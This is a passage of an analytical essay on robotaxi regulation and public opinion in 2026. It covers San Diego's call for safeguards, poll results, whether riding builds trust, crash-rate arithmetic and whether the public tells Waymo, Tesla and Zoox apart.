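San Diego's city council called for more safeguards on robotaxis on 14 September 2026, after months of headlines about the cars getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In one case, video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March (Dallas Observer, 2026). San Diego's decision was milder than the freeway ban because California's state agencies issue the permits, so a city council can ask for safeguards but can't take the cars off the road.

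The freeway ban came after Waymos drove into closed lanes, and San Diego's vote came after reports of obstruction. Neither decision followed a famous crash. A death in Dallas and a life-threatening injury in Phoenix do not seem to have led to restrictions on the cars. In these cases at least, officials responded to what the robotaxis had done rather than to how badly anyone was hurt. A car's behaviour is a better guide to what the rest of its fleet will do than the severity of an injury. The suspension of new licences in China after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan was also a response to the cars' behaviour.

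Politicians who want stricter rules have public support. In YouGov's poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Respondents also opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, by 51% to 31%. Batur and Pendyala found that about three in four people thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Most of these people have never ridden in a robotaxi and many never will, but if enough of them complain to the officials who issue permits, a company can lose its permit and have to stop service.

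### Whether riding builds trust

People who have ridden in robotaxis are more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Robotaxi companies would like to believe that riding builds this trust, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to ride.

If riding changed nobody's mind, and self-selection explains the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, comfortable people must have been seven or eight times as likely to take a ride as everyone else. By Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 247 of every 1,000 adults are comfortable riding alone, and about 70 have ridden. Of those 70, 72%, or about 50, are comfortable. So about 20% of comfortable adults have ridden (50 of 247), compared with just under 3% of the rest (20 of 753).

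In the same survey, people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65, and those with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger and better educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general. Self-selection could therefore account for the entire gap, although the survey can't show that it does.

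Studies that question the same people before and after a drive avoid this problem. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues found that trust rose among people they put in a Level 3 Mercedes, and trust also rose during the simulated drives in Ulm. Riding probably raises trust, at least among volunteers and in the short term. But these people sat in the driver's seat, and someone who has to be persuaded to ride in the back of a driverless car may react differently.

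Waymo could have tested in Dallas whether riding changes people's trust. Everyone on the waiting list wanted to ride, so comparing the people it had admitted with those still waiting would have removed most of the self-selection, provided that it admitted people at random. It could still offer free rides to a random half of a group of reluctant people and later survey both halves, including those who declined.

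Even if riding builds trust, it may not make that trust more accurate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a rider who takes 50 five-mile trips has about a 99.97% chance of avoiding such a crash. In a fleet ten times as dangerous, her chance would be 99.7%. She would almost certainly have no crash in either fleet, and would presumably end up just as relaxed.

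She does learn from 50 trips whether the car brakes smoothly, gets stuck or drops her at the wrong door, because these things happen often enough for her own experience to be good evidence. Fifty trips are too small a sample to judge the risk of a crash, so for that she is better off with the statistics for the whole fleet. The single-driver model helps her here, because the fleet's 271 million miles are a large sample of the driver that will pick her up.

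### Whether people tell the companies apart

Most of the 2026 polls asked about driverless cars in general, so they can't show whether people distinguish one company from another. The Los Angeles survey used Waymo as its example, but Waymo was the only robotaxi service in the county, so the results can't separate opinions of the company from opinions of robotaxis.

YouGov's brand tracking concerns Waymo alone. A fall in Waymo's score would show that people think worse of Waymo in particular only if Tesla's and Zoox's scores stayed level. If all three fell together, the cause would more likely be a change in how people see robotaxis in general.

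Journalists and local officials often group robotaxi companies together. The Dallas Observer introduces the trouble in Austin as a problem with autonomous vehicles, then describes a Waymo blocking an ambulance. Austin's public dashboard, which had listed 31 incidents in 2026 when the article appeared in May, covers automated driving systems as a class. San Diego's council also wanted safeguards for robotaxis in general. Grouping the companies makes sense for a rule about ambulances, which every company's cars should let through, but it does little to help residents work out whose cars cause the trouble.

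The agencies that issue permits distinguish between companies more than the public does. California's DMV restricted Waymo in 2026 and left other companies' permits alone, as it had done with Cruise in 2023. The DMV has to name a company to act, whereas a newspaper reader or survey respondent can oppose "driverless cars" in general.

Austin would be a good place to test whether the public distinguishes between robotaxi companies after a crash, because both Waymo and Tesla operate there. A pollster could ask residents to rate each service every month. After the next crash by one company, the polls would show within weeks whether the other company's rating had fallen too.
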